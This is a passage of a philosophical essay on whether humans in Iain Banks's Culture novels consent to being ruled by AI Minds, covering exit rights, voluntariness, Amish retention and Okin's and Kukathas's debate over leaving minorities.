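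A state could meet some of these conditions by giving everyone a formal choice at adulthood. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that staying would then be genuine consent, and that the unpleasantness of emigrating would not make the choice involuntary. Simmons doubts this, because no procedure can let people take their home and friends with them. A Hub could easily run such a procedure, with a clear question, a period for answering and a deadline. The remaining dispute would be about how much a person loses by saying no.

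People in the Culture plainly like living there, but this doesn't establish that they have consented to it. Simmons answers arguments that treat approval as consent by separating consent as an attitude from consent as an act. People can consent to things they dislike, such as having a tooth out, and approve of things they never agreed to. He allows that behaviour may show that a person would have consented if asked, which is probably true of most people in the Culture. Doctors rely on a similar presumption when a patient arrives unconscious, because they can't ask, but the Minds can ask people in the Culture directly.

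Voting doesn't establish consent either. Replying to Simmons in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) argues that express consent arises chiefly from seeking to vote, and treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person may rebut. Simmons denies that voting is normally a sign of consent, since many people vote with no intention of consenting to anything. In the Culture everyone has a vote without seeking one. Someone who votes on a new park accepts at most the result of that ballot, which wasn't about whether the Hub should be in charge. Davis's presumption would also fail for exactly the people who complain, because they could rebut it by announcing that they don't accept the Minds' rule.

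Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This version suits the Culture best, because Banks's essay mentions no movement against the Minds. But people also keep quiet when they expect protest to achieve nothing, and a population that cannot remove its rulers has good reason to expect that.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls compared leaving a country with leaving a church. A believer who loses his faith can leave his church without moving away, but an emigrant leaves the society she grew up in and the language she learned to think in. Rawls held that these ties begin so early, and are normally so strong, that the right to emigrate does not make political authority freely accepted, whereas liberty of conscience does make a church's authority freely accepted. Moving from one Orbital to another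 is more like changing churches, but the new Orbital is also run by a Hub.

Rawls added that people may, over a lifetime of reflection, come to freely accept the principles that guide and limit the power over them. This gives the Culture's defenders a stronger argument than residence alone, because some citizens must have thought hard about the Minds and approved. However, Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a constitutional state, and the Culture's humans have no way to hold a Mind to its principles, even if those principles are admirable.

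### Desert City and Wired City

Even if a Hub did ask everyone, it would matter why people said yes. Serena Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, argues that freedom is not enough to make a choice voluntary. Hirose's review of her book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* quotes her definition that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard. By this definition, a man who takes a dangerous job because he would otherwise starve does not choose it voluntarily, even though nobody has threatened him.

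She illustrates the distinction with two cities, which Colburn (2008) retells in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy lives in Desert City and wants to leave. Nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die in the desert. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in Wired City, behind a fence that nobody can cross, so she is not free to leave. She still stays voluntarily, because she likes the city and has no wish to go.

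A contented citizen of the Culture is like Wendy without the fence. She stays because her friends are there and she enjoys her life. If the Minds put up a fence tomorrow, her staying would be just as voluntary. This is awkward for the exit reply, because the freedom to leave doesn't make contented people's staying any more voluntary. It does help outsiders tell who is contented, since Wendy behind her fence looks much like a prisoner. But staying willingly is still not the same as agreeing to how a place is run, since Wendy stays willingly without ever having agreed to the fence.

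A discontented citizen is in Daisy's position if she stays because she would lack something like food or shelter anywhere else. If she could have a tolerable life elsewhere and stays because the Culture is nicer, she stays voluntarily, however much she complains. Colburn argues that an option is unacceptable only if it involves serious harm, more than anyone could reasonably expect the person choosing to bear, and not just because another option is far better.

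Colburn also counts harm to people whose well-being the person choosing treats as her own. A mother might accept the risk of an ordinary human lifespan for herself but find it unbearable for her young son. The risk to him would then put her in the same position as a resident of Desert City.

Whether someone stays voluntarily also depends on what she believes. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, but she still acts non-voluntarily because she acts on her belief. A citizen who stays in the Culture because she wrongly thinks life outside it is always short and brutal would likewise be staying non-voluntarily. On an Orbital, she would probably check this through the Hub, so she would rely on the Mind she might leave to tell her what leaving would be like. Nothing in Banks's essay suggests that Hubs lie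 about this.

The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that acceptability is a matter of degree. Rich and poor countries disagree about what income is acceptable, and a person may reject an option merely because it is too far below what they have now. He even claims that nothing a person can choose is really unacceptable, which is hard to believe of death by thirst. But the Culture shows how much the standard matters. A life of seventy years with occasional toothache is ordinary on Earth, but it might horrify someone who expected to feel twenty-five for three centuries. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that Olsaretti's own examples of unacceptable options are ones that deprive people of basic needs such as food, water and shelter. By that standard, most discontented citizens have somewhere acceptable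 to go.

### What leavers lose

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished three kinds of cost that people may face when they leave a religious or cultural group. *Intrinsic* costs are part of leaving itself. For example, someone who leaves a church loses its sacraments, which no government can give back. *Associative* costs come from what other members are free to do, such as no longer inviting the person who left to dinner. *External* costs are other kinds of loss, such as being fired for changing faith, and Barry thought a state may properly concern itself with these.

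All three kinds of cost appear in *Hofer v. Hofer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1970. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church. Hutterites hold their property in common, so the men owned nothing after years of work on the farm, and they sued for a share of the colony's assets. The majority refused because the colony's articles gave former members no share. Justice Pigeon argued in dissent that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that take this away. The men had lost their religious fellowship (an intrinsic cost), their livelihood (an external cost) and presumably the company of many neighbours (an associative cost).

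Someone who leaves the Culture for a society with money and landlords loses a life without either. This cost is intrinsic, because nobody could supply that life there. The associative costs may be severe, since friends who thought her new home barbaric might stop speaking to her. The loss of medicine, ships and drones is an external cost, and so is Contact's supervision, because somebody decided on those terms and could have decided otherwise.

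The Hutterites had a stronger claim than she does in one respect. They had built the colony's wealth by their labour, whereas human work in the Culture is, according to Banks, "indistinguishable from play". She would have to claim her share as an heir. Humans helped found the Culture, and she is as much their descendant as the neighbour who stays. Locke would probably have rejected this claim, since he thought a son can ordinarily inherit his father's land only by submitting to the government it lies under. But a ruler could use that rule to attach conditions to nearly everything worth having.

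Defenders of the Culture can reply that the Minds take nothing from someone who leaves and merely stop giving. Bornschein treats dismissal from a job as the same kind of withheld benefit. Whether the description fits depends on the comparison, since an emigrant is worse off than before she left but no worse off than if the Minds had never existed. If she has a right to part of what the Culture holds in common, the Minds are confiscating her share.

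The purpose of the loss also matters, because a penalty is meant to punish or deter people, whereas Contact's terms protect the civilisation that receives the emigrant. The terms seem milder when the locals are in no danger, as Genar-Hofoen's new body suggests. The loss is therefore better described as the end of a gift than as a penalty. Protecting the locals is a good reason to end it, though it justifies withholding a warship more easily than a course of medicine.

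Even if the Minds punish nobody for leaving the Culture, people may stay because they have no acceptable alternative. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) cites Milo Minderbinder, the wartime profiteer in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, who raised the price of food in his mess halls until the men had to give him all their pay to eat. Milo detested coercion, and the men could refuse to pay, but then they would starve. The Minds charge nothing, but they control the supply, and ending a gift can also leave people without a real choice.

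*The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* concludes that the best way to secure an exit option in a modern industrial economy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Contact could do something similar by giving each emigrant what an ordinary local has. This would hardly give emigrants too great an advantage, but Banks doesn't say whether Contact does it.

The defender now has a good answer to Hume. His passenger would drown if he left the ship, but a citizen of the Culture can ask to be taken to another civilisation. She has many to choose from, since Banks puts the number of major space-faring civilisations at a few dozen and the minor ones at hundreds. Surgeons can alter her body to suit the place, and a ship could presumably teach her the language on the way, whereas Hume's peasant could not afford to learn one. She would mostly be giving up comfort that few people elsewhere have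 ever had.

A fairer comparison would be a liner on which families have lived for generations. Anyone who asks can go ashore, but the ship's doctor stays aboard. Some ports are squalid and others are pleasant. A passenger who has looked at the pleasant ones and stays on the liner is probably there voluntarily.

### Agreeing to have no say

A passenger who stays on a liner has not necessarily agreed to have no say in where it goes. Simmons notes, in partial defence of Locke, that the benefits of government come as a package, so a man who uses the highway also gets the police and the army. Similarly, a Culture citizen who wants its medicine and her old friends, but would like humans to be in charge, has to accept the Minds' rule along with the rest. Her staying shows that she prefers the whole package to whatever she could get outside, but not that she consents to the Minds' rule.

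People also cannot consent to what others hide from them. In *Excession*, some Minds secretly plot to bring about a war. Someone who was happy for a Hub to run the trains and the library cannot have consented to that plot.

Suppose a Hub tells a woman that she will live well and will never be able to overrule it, and she says yes. Locke, who is usually cited in support of consent, would deny that her answer binds her. In a passage that Simmons quotes, he writes that nobody can "put himself under the absolute, arbitrary power of another", because nobody has such power over his own life to give away.

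Simmons thinks this is too strict. A promise to a villain can bind, and so can deliberate consent to an unjust institution, although the duty to fight injustice may outweigh the resulting obligation. But what a person agrees to also matters. In *Forms and conditions*, an encyclopedia entry on consent, Simmons (1998) notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. He suggests that the right to freedom may be impossible to give up, or that creating a moral obligation to do something immoral may be contradictory.

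The Hub's offer differs from slavery because the woman can change her mind and go. People often give up their say on such terms. A monk vows obedience to his abbot and may later leave the monastery. A patient gives a surgeon complete control for three hours. If the woman understands the offer, and if someone raised among Minds can judge it, her agreement looks valid as long as she can withdraw it. She would then have little ground to complain that the Minds wrong her by ruling her. This argument depends on her freedom to leave, because without it she would have made the kind of agreement that the law refuses to enforce.

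A resident's agreement binds only that resident. Locke insisted that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, and the ten billion residents of an Orbital cannot consent on behalf of a neighbour who says no. If the Hub did ask everyone, that neighbour could refuse and leave. She could also refuse and stay because her mother and everyone else she loves live there. The Hub would then be ruling her without her consent.

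## Whether people raised in the Culture are able to choose to leave

A person may be free to leave a place and still be unable to, because her upbringing gave her no wish to live anywhere else, or no idea how. Political philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with religious and cultural minorities in liberal countries, such as the Amish and the Hutterites, who raise their own children and hope to keep them. The Culture is much larger and richer, but most children who grow up in it seem to stay too, so the same doubts apply.

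### The dispute over leaving a minority

In *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’ in the Political Theory of Cultural Diversity*, Fagan (2006) considers the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's case for the right to leave the most ambitious. Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. A community may live by strict or unequal rules, and the state should neither reform it nor judge its worth, but no authority may make anyone stay. Kukathas calls the right to leave the individual's "only fundamental right". Any other rights follow from it or come from the community.

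Kukathas does not require people to reflect on their lives before their choices count. He thinks much of what we cherish comes from whim or accident, and some communities see no value in self-direction. The Culture does well by this standard. Kukathas thinks the wish to leave is reason enough to go, so he might object to Linter's ship considering whether Linter was mad, but he would find little else to criticize.

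Susan Moller Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, replied that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. She was thinking of women and girls in patriarchal communities. If a girl's parents take her out of school early, marry her off young and teach her that a good woman obeys, she has the same legal right to leave as her brother but much less chance of using it. Okin wanted a realistic right of exit, which would depend on what happens to a girl long before she thinks of going. She also pointed out that many women want better treatment where they are, without having to give up their religion or their relatives.

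Fagan supports Okin's side with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law allows them to divorce like anyone else. But they grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes her a mature woman, and their parents might be too ashamed to take them back. Fagan argues that a right to leave can help when a community forbids something or threatens to banish people, but helps much less when a woman would no longer know who she was if she left.

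One of the women Fagan quotes says that her culture is like blood in her veins. She also calls the honour she had to uphold "false", so her upbringing hadn't stopped her from judging it. Her case is good evidence that an upbringing can make leaving terrible, but weaker evidence that it can make leaving unthinkable. People who couldn't conceive of leaving would be hard to find, because they would have no complaint to report.

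The philosopher Leslie Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, discussed minorities within minorities, such as a gay man in a strict church. They are often more vulnerable than the group as a whole, and Green argued that they have rights against it. The ability to leave does not replace those rights, since having to leave home to escape unfair treatment is also a hardship. The Culture's internal minority would be people who like nearly everything about it but want humans in charge, and letting them emigrate does not meet that demand.

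Kukathas can answer critics of this kind because he holds that people are free if they may act on the preferences they have. He accepts that upbringing affects what people want, but thinks that what they want has no bearing on whether they are free. He opens *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012) with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, wrote in 1899. She says that she could break with the old traditions if she did not love her parents. It would be strange to say that this love made her less free, although it may have restrained her more than a law could.

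Kukathas also distrusts the remedy. If some upbringings leave people unfit to choose, somebody has to decide which ones, and in practice that means the state. Small religious groups have good reason to fear a government with that power. In the Culture, however, the Minds already have more power than any government, and the critics are worried about the Minds' influence.

If the Minds altered every embryo so that nobody could ever want to leave, they would never have to stop anyone, and the right Kukathas describes would remain intact. Yet few people would call such a population free to go. Kukathas could fairly reply that he was writing about priests and parents, who have never had this power. But a theory that covers the Minds must include some limit on how far they may shape what people want.

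### What the Amish show

The best-known court case about such an upbringing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one a Conservative Amish Mennonite, kept their children at home after the eighth grade, when they were fourteen or fifteen. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court ruled that the convictions violated the fathers' right to practise their religion.

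The fathers accepted reading and arithmetic but objected to high school because it would take their children away during the years when young people learn to enjoy manual work and prepare for baptism. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their community, which would mean that the Amish way of life depends partly on teenagers not learning some of what high school teaches.

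Wisconsin argued that some children would leave the Amish and be badly equipped for life outside. The majority called this highly speculative and thought employers would welcome their practical skills and habits of hard work. That is a fair answer to the fear that they would end up on welfare, but it is less helpful to a girl who wants to be a doctor. Justice White voted with the majority but found the question close, because some of the children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and he thought the state could legitimately try to keep such options open.

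Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children, fifteen-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said that her religion was her only reason for not going to school, so Douglas agreed with the Court about her father. He disagreed about the fathers of Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller because those two children had not given their views. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that students had a right to be "masters of their own destiny". Okin's title seems to echo the phrase.

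Hearing the children would have been better than not hearing them. But if Vernon had given the same answer as Frieda, he would have done so at fourteen, after an upbringing intended to produce that answer. A hearing can show that a child disagrees with his parents, but not easily whether he has ever been in a position to disagree.

The justices also differed about how many people left. The majority saw no specific evidence of losses, while Douglas cited a scholar who had found a loss of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church, and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Most young Amish people now stay. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson also gives a figure of about 85 per cent, from a study of more than 263,000 Amish people.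 The study mainly covers 2002 to 2011, according to the website Amish America, though Anderson thinks that even fewer have left recently.

These figures show that leaving is possible, since about one in seven people born Amish does it, and they can't all have had unusual parents. We can infer much less from them about why the other six stay. Some may love the life, some may dread losing their families, and some may be unable to picture anything else, but the 85 per cent includes them all.

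The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that the retention rate is 97 per cent in one strict group, the Andy Weaver Amish, and that fewer people leave groups with harsher shunning. A high rate can therefore partly reflect how leavers are treated. Shunning is probably not the whole explanation, because the Amish generally shun only people who leave after baptism, and most people who leave do so before it. Groups that shun harshly are probably also strict about other things, including how much of the outside world their children see.

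Changing one condition at a time would give stronger evidence. If Amish teenagers went to high school and 85 per cent of them still joined the church, ignorance would be a poor explanation for their staying. Converts are also useful evidence, since they did not have the upbringing. Anderson found only 154 in seventy or eighty years. This suggests that the life appeals only to those raised for it, but doesn't prove it, because becoming Amish is hard.

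Banks gives no retention rate for the Culture. If people left it as often as they leave the Amish, about 4.5 trillion of every thirty trillion people born there would emigrate, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that "some people" go. The Amish at least ask their young people to make a decision at baptism, while nobody in the Culture has to make one.

### A Culture childhood

The Culture would not have let the three fathers do what they did. According to Banks, education there is most intense until the age of thirty-five or forty, roughly the first tenth of life, and continues until death. Depriving a child of the chance of education counts as maltreatment, and people close to the parents may respond by supervising the child's development, usually after a small vote and with the help of a Mind.

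Most of the obstacles Okin described are also absent from the Culture. No woman needs a husband for her income or her standing, and anyone who finds life as a woman unrewarding can become a man in about a year. People can look up other civilisations and visit some of them. They also have time to experiment. A woman of sixty could spend thirty years on another planet, decide it was a mistake, and come home with more than two centuries left to live.

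Someone raised in the Culture might lack some of the skills she needed outside it. Banks told Roberts that creative work in the Culture stays at an amateur level, since there is no money in it and people know that almost any Mind could do it better. But an amateur potter with a century of practice could probably make a living wherever people buy pots. She would find it harder to deal with landlords and policemen, because she would never have met one. She could study them before she left, a kind of preparation the Amish fathers did not want for their children.

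It is less clear what would happen if she had a young son and wanted to take him to a planet with few schools, a case Banks doesn't discuss. Depriving a child of education is maltreatment in the Culture, so her neighbours might think themselves entitled to step in. That would protect him from the narrow upbringing that worried Douglas, but it would also make it very hard for her to leave.

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* argues that the alterations people inherit have also shaped their characters, and that they live in a "sugar bowl" without noticing. If so, they may be less able to choose to leave. A commenter on the essay thought it exaggerated how alike people in the Culture are, since two groups in *Look to Windward* argue for centuries about a cable-car system. The novels also show very few of the Culture's thirty trillion people, and Banks may not have invented many difficult ones.

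Banks lists alterations affecting humans' health, pain, pleasure and intelligence, but he never says that anyone has altered their loyalties. He did tell Roberts that our species might have to find and destroy any genes for xenophobia before it could live like the Culture. But in the same interview he wondered whether our genes also make us too uncritical of authority. People altered to remove both traits would presumably be harder to control than we are.

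Banks says outright that Culture AIs are designed to want to live and to understand things, and to find their own existence rewarding. A drone's contentment is therefore partly a product of its design. Still, these desires are broad and don't tie the drone to the Culture, and a drone that wants new experiences has a good reason to leave in search of them.

People in the Culture learn at least part of their contentment. Banks says that the average person knows how lucky they are, and that education keeps reminding people of those who have suffered and still suffer elsewhere. He thinks the Culture needs this lesson to avoid becoming decadent. Everything in the lesson seems to be true, and it teaches that the unfortunate are no less worthy. But a child who hears about other societies mainly as places where people suffer may grow up wanting to help them without ever considering living in one.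 The lesson is fair only if teachers also describe civilisations where people live well without Minds in charge, and Banks doesn't say whether they do.

The Culture's people also grow up speaking Marain, a language the Culture designed. Banks told Roberts that it was supposed to be free of cultural bias while encouraging people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, but admitted that this made it "not really culturally neutral at all". Someone brought up speaking Marain might find it hard to take seriously a society built on honour or worship. But they would probably also be better than most people at spotting bad arguments, including those in favour of the Minds.

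The effect of Marain also seems to wear off. In *The Player of Games*, the champion game-player Gurgeh spends many months in a cruel empire and starts to think rather like the people there. The narrator attributes this partly to his speaking their language. If that can happen to an adult, Marain doesn't fix anybody's outlook for life.

### Adaptive preference

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person wants only what her circumstances have shaped her to want. For example, the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An essay in Boston Review that draws on Okin's work argues that a right to leave won't be enough for girls whose teachers have made them unable to scrutinise the practices they grew up with. It adds that nobody has to respect preferences that people have adapted to unjust conditions.

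Every upbringing shapes desire, so the Culture's influence on its contented citizens doesn't by itself show that they aren't free to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of culture as an all-encompassing whole that shapes most aspects of a person's life. The daughter of secular Londoners is very unlikely to become a nun, but we still consider her free to become one. If influence alone made a choice void, Linter's decision to leave would be void along with his friends' decisions to stay, because he grew up in the Culture too.

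Chambers proposes a narrower test in *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, arguing that injustice is likely when influence and disadvantage occur together, as when social pressure leads women to choose things that make them less equal. Most of what the Culture teaches its people to enjoy is good for them, so the Culture easily passes this test on health, leisure and friendship. But its people grow up used to having no power over the Minds, and the two sides already disagree about whether this is a disadvantage when the Minds treat them so well.

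People can also go along with an arrangement without having been conditioned to accept it. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Parekh thinks that critics who saw only subordination misread them. Someone in the Culture may likewise have thought carefully about the Minds and decided that she would rather spend her three centuries on music than on supervising them.

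A preference is adaptive if someone rejects an option because she can't have it. One way to test for this is to make the option available. Most adults can leave the Culture, so a woman who says she doesn't want to is probably not expressing an adaptive preference. She can't govern her own Orbital, however. If she says she would hate to do that anyway, she may be right about herself, but she would also say so if her preference were adaptive.

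Another way is to ask people who have lived both lives. Banks applies this idea to sex. He argues that because people in the Culture can change sex easily, more and more of them will become whichever sex has the better life, which will show the society if it is being unfair. The numbers are evidence of this because so many people have tried both. Contact's staff can similarly compare the Culture with other societies, and most of the staff in the novels stay with the Culture, although they always visit other societies under its protection.

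Immigrants are better witnesses than people raised in the Culture, because they grew up elsewhere. Banks's readers are witnesses too, in a way, since they learned their preferences on Earth and some who argued about the Culture online said they would gladly live there. These readers' preferences are strong evidence that people could want the Culture's way of life without having grown up in it, as nobody needs conditioning to prefer four hundred years of good health to eighty years of poorer health.

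A person's decision to stay in the Culture, or to return to it, is weaker evidence about the Minds' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberal Feminism* distinguishes personal autonomy, living a life of one's own choosing, from political autonomy, helping to shape the conditions one lives under. People in the Culture have a great deal of personal autonomy and can compare it with what other societies offer. To judge political autonomy fairly, they would need to have lived in a society as comfortable as the Culture but governed by humans. An emigrant who moves to a self-governing planet also loses the Culture's medicine, so if she returns after ten years, it may only be for medical care.

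## Whether anywhere lies outside the Minds' reach

The refuge argument assumes that someone who wants to live under a human government can find one that the Minds do not control. Banks's galaxy has many places that might take her in, and she could live well in some of them. But Contact can travel to nearly all of them and often interferes where it goes, so she might move a thousand light years and still live under the Minds' power.

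### How much of the galaxy the Minds run

The Minds occupy only a small part of the galaxy. Banks calls the Culture "thinly spread", and Norman, citing *Excession*, says it fills about five per cent of each region. The galaxy has a few dozen major civilisations, hundreds of minor ones, and tens of thousands of species that might yet develop space travel. The Culture is one of the more energetic societies of its time, but nothing in the essay suggests that the other major civilisations take orders from it.

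A society can occupy little space and still have great power, as a navy does at sea. Contact's largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, each carry everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do. Banks compares one to a large state, and arguably to a whole planet. People with our level of technology could not stop such a ship, or even the much smaller *Arbitrary*, from doing as it pleased.

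*Why the Culture Wins*, by the philosopher Joseph Heath, argues that the Culture also spreads by changing the societies it meets. In the past, he thinks, a culture spread largely because it supported strong institutions, as Rome's did. Once technology has solved the problems of producing food and keeping order, institutions no longer give any culture an advantage, and the culture that people find most appealing spreads. The Culture offers endless pleasure, and it reproduces itself through Contact, which intervenes on the side that shares the Culture's values. People in the Culture see this as helping the good side to win, although to an outsider it looks like a society copying itself.

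If this is right, places of refuge are disappearing. In a note, Heath quotes Beychae, a retired statesman in *Use of Weapons*, who suspects the Culture of believing that "every civilization should be run by its machines". An emigrant might find a planet with an elected human government, only for Contact's allies there to spend the next century handing power to AIs. Heath's own example doesn't show that Contact goes this far. He says that Contact works against "carbon fascists", people who hold that only human experience has any value in itself, but a society can give machines rights without putting them in charge.

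Banks rejected readings of this kind. According to his essay, Contact designs its methods to avoid turning other civilisations into "miniature versions of the Culture". In an interview that Norman quotes, he repeats the denial but adds that advanced civilisations will probably end up like the Culture anyway. Someone looking for a refuge would then lose it whether or not anyone intended that. More reassuringly, he thinks that machines with a taste for new experience would find a uniform universe unbearable, so the Minds have a selfish reason to keep other ways of life going. But a galaxy could contain many different ways of life and still have machines in charge everywhere.

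The stories count against the stronger parts of Heath's reading. He writes that the Culture changes every society it encounters, yet it leaves Earth alone in "The State of the Art". It also absorbed only a few Idirans after defeating them in a war with 851 billion casualties. Norman points out that many of the others went into exile or set up independent habitats. But they did so "under the Culture's eye", and the Idirans' own computer network effectively became a Mind. Heath is probably right that the Culture tends to change other societies, but this takes centuries and doesn't happen everywhere, so an emigrant needs only a place that the Culture won't change in her lifetime.

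### Three kinds of destination

A woman who moves to a planet outside the Culture escapes the Hub that ran her home, but she comes under the power of whoever governs there, perhaps a king or an elected council. At best, she gains a share in a government that its people can dismiss, which nobody on an Orbital has. But most inhabited planets are far weaker than the Culture, so Contact can steer her whole new society. She may never find out, whereas everyone on an Orbital knows that the Hub is in charge. In *Inversions*, for example, a king's doctor is apparently an agent of Special Circumstances, but as far as the court can tell, only humans rule the kingdom.

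Contact may never interfere with a peaceful planet. Norman argues that it acts against a weaker society only when that society seriously threatens the freedom or existence of others, and with so many species to watch, it must leave most of them alone most of the time. The emigrant could then have the life she hoped for, though Contact would still have the power to intervene.

The Culture cannot command the other major civilisations, which are its equals. The Idirans kept it retreating for the whole first phase of their war, and in peacetime Contact considers how its neighbours will react before it lets a new group join. If Contact wanted to interfere with someone who had left to live in one of these civilisations, it would have to ask that civilisation or risk a quarrel. She would be further out of the Minds' power there than in any weaker society, but she would be in the power of rulers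 who owe her nothing and whom the Culture can't easily restrain on her behalf. Those rulers may well be machines too, since Banks thought AI was probably inevitable even for our own species.

The Gzilt of *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) come closest to an ideal refuge. They are humanoids about as advanced as the Culture, which they nearly joined at its foundation. Their warships are run by uploaded copies of the crews, where the Culture would use Minds. They show that people can be strong enough to resist the Minds without living under any. But almost the entire civilisation Sublimes at the end of the book, so people leaving the Culture could no longer move there.

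Breakaway groups offer more protection from Contact than a weak planet does, but less of a change from life under the Minds. Someone who joins the Peace Faction escapes the majority's decisions and comes under a Mind that has also left. The Faction's fleet protects her from Contact far better than a private starship could, but only because Minds run it. Apart from the Gzilt, who are the main exception, any society strong enough to resist the Minds has machines of similar power, and humans fully control only societies weak enough for Contact to overrule.

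### Following people who leave

Some of Contact's supervision has a good reason, which is to protect the people emigrants live among. An emigrant who remembered his school chemistry could arm one Bronze Age town against all the others, and the victims would have had no say in his coming. He got that advantage from the Culture, so the Culture has some responsibility for how he uses it. Real countries accept a similar responsibility when they prosecute their citizens for crimes committed abroad, and this doesn't mean that those citizens never left.

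A country that prosecutes people for what they do abroad has to name the crimes in advance, the foreign government may refuse to hand the person over, and the accused gets a trial. Contact's option to interfere has none of these limits. It applies equally to a potter who only wants to vote in village elections. Protecting the villagers justifies a power to stop her from harming them, but not a power to overrule her whenever Contact sees fit. Contact could manage with a narrower power, like the one Banks describes over people who fly their own starships.

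Even under a narrower rule, the potter would remain within the Minds' power, because Contact could overthrow the government of the planet she moved to. The same is true of everyone there, including people whose ancestors never heard of the Culture, so she would be no worse off than her neighbours. She would still have left the Culture in the sense that matters to most emigrants, because her work, her friends and her daily troubles would all be new.

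In Contact's defence, the *Arbitrary* let Linter stay on Earth although it thought he was making a mistake, and it let him run the risks that killed him. If Contact overruled emigrants lightly, he would have been an obvious candidate. His case is good evidence that leavers can live as they choose, but only while Contact lets them. Norman quotes an interview in which Banks said that the Culture "can prove statistically" that interfering is right. Such a proof could hold across a thousand planets and still be wrong about the one where an emigrant has settled.

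### Whether the options are good enough

A place without Minds is no use as a refuge if life there is too narrow or too hard. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people can shape their own lives only if they have an adequate range of options, and he imagined two people who don't. A man trapped in a pit for life has enough food, but all his choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she can think only about how to escape it, and all her choices are about staying alive.

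Some human-governed planets in the novels would put an emigrant close to the position of Raz's hunted woman. A peasant in a kingdom at war has little time for self-government, even if the king allows it. Life in the Culture is about as far as possible from life in Raz's pit. But Raz thought that variety matters more than number, and that hundreds of identical houses give a buyer less choice than one town flat and one suburban house. Orbitals differ in scenery, company and customs, but nearly all of them have a Hub in charge. For someone who cares about who rules, they are like the identical houses, and only places outside the Culture add variety.

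Raz did not think autonomy depends on any one option. A modern Londoner can't become a medieval knight, but she is no less autonomous for that. A defender of the Culture could say the same of a citizen who can't find a society without Minds, given how much else she can do. This is a strong reply if the complaint is that her life is too narrow, but it doesn't address the complaint that the Minds dominate her, since a despot could also offer his subjects a wide range of careers and pastimes.

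Raz also required independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person choosing. An emigrant may have good options in her new country but still lack independence if Contact is secretly arranging its politics.

### If everyone wanted to go

A way out that works for one person may not work for many. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door shuts for good after one person goes through. Suppose nobody tries, perhaps because the room is comfortable. Each person is then free to leave, but only on condition that the others don't, and at least nine will remain whatever happens. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He was thinking of workers, any of whom might escape wage labour by opening a shop, although the whole working class could not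 live by shopkeeping.

Neither transport nor living space would stop a mass departure from the Culture. Its ships already carry up to a tenth of the population at any time. Banks calculates that the matter in one planet the size of Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. The Culture's thirty trillion people would need 600 Orbitals, which would take two-fifths of that matter. But a Hub normally controls the building of an Orbital and then runs it, so the people who left would probably still need Minds, or machines like them, to look after their new habitats.

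If one per cent of the Culture left, 300 billion people would need homes, more than 35 times the present population of the Earth. Planets that humans run could not take that many. A few dozen arrivals might do a Bronze Age kingdom no harm, but a few million would take it over even if they behaved well. Contact would have to stop them for the same reason that it supervises emigrants now. The major civilisations have more room, but each would decide how many foreigners to accept. Moving to a place without Minds is therefore rather like leaving Cohen's room, because people are free to do it only while few of them try.

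Cohen did not think collective unfreedom is always bad. If a hotel with a hundred guests provides a coach with forty seats, they can't all take the trip, but nobody minds if only thirty want to go. He objected to the workers' situation because those who remain have to put themselves under someone else's command. People who could not get out of the Culture would live very pleasantly, but they too would remain under someone else's command. Freedom to leave therefore does much more for a single discontented citizen than for the Culture's humans as a group.

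### Whether some ruler is unavoidable

A defender can point out that people on Earth have no such refuge either. States claim almost all the land, and a person who emigrates from one has to live under another. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit addresses this problem in *On the People's Terms* (2012), because he understands freedom as the absence of domination, and states coerce people all the time. He argues that the lack of a stateless place does not by itself mean that a state dominates people. People have to live under states because of history, rather than the will of any one state. A state that allows people to leave is not confining them, even if other countries won't let them in. It also could not fairly let some residents opt out of its laws while their neighbours have to obey. These facts limit people's choices much as a mountain range does, without putting them at anyone's mercy.

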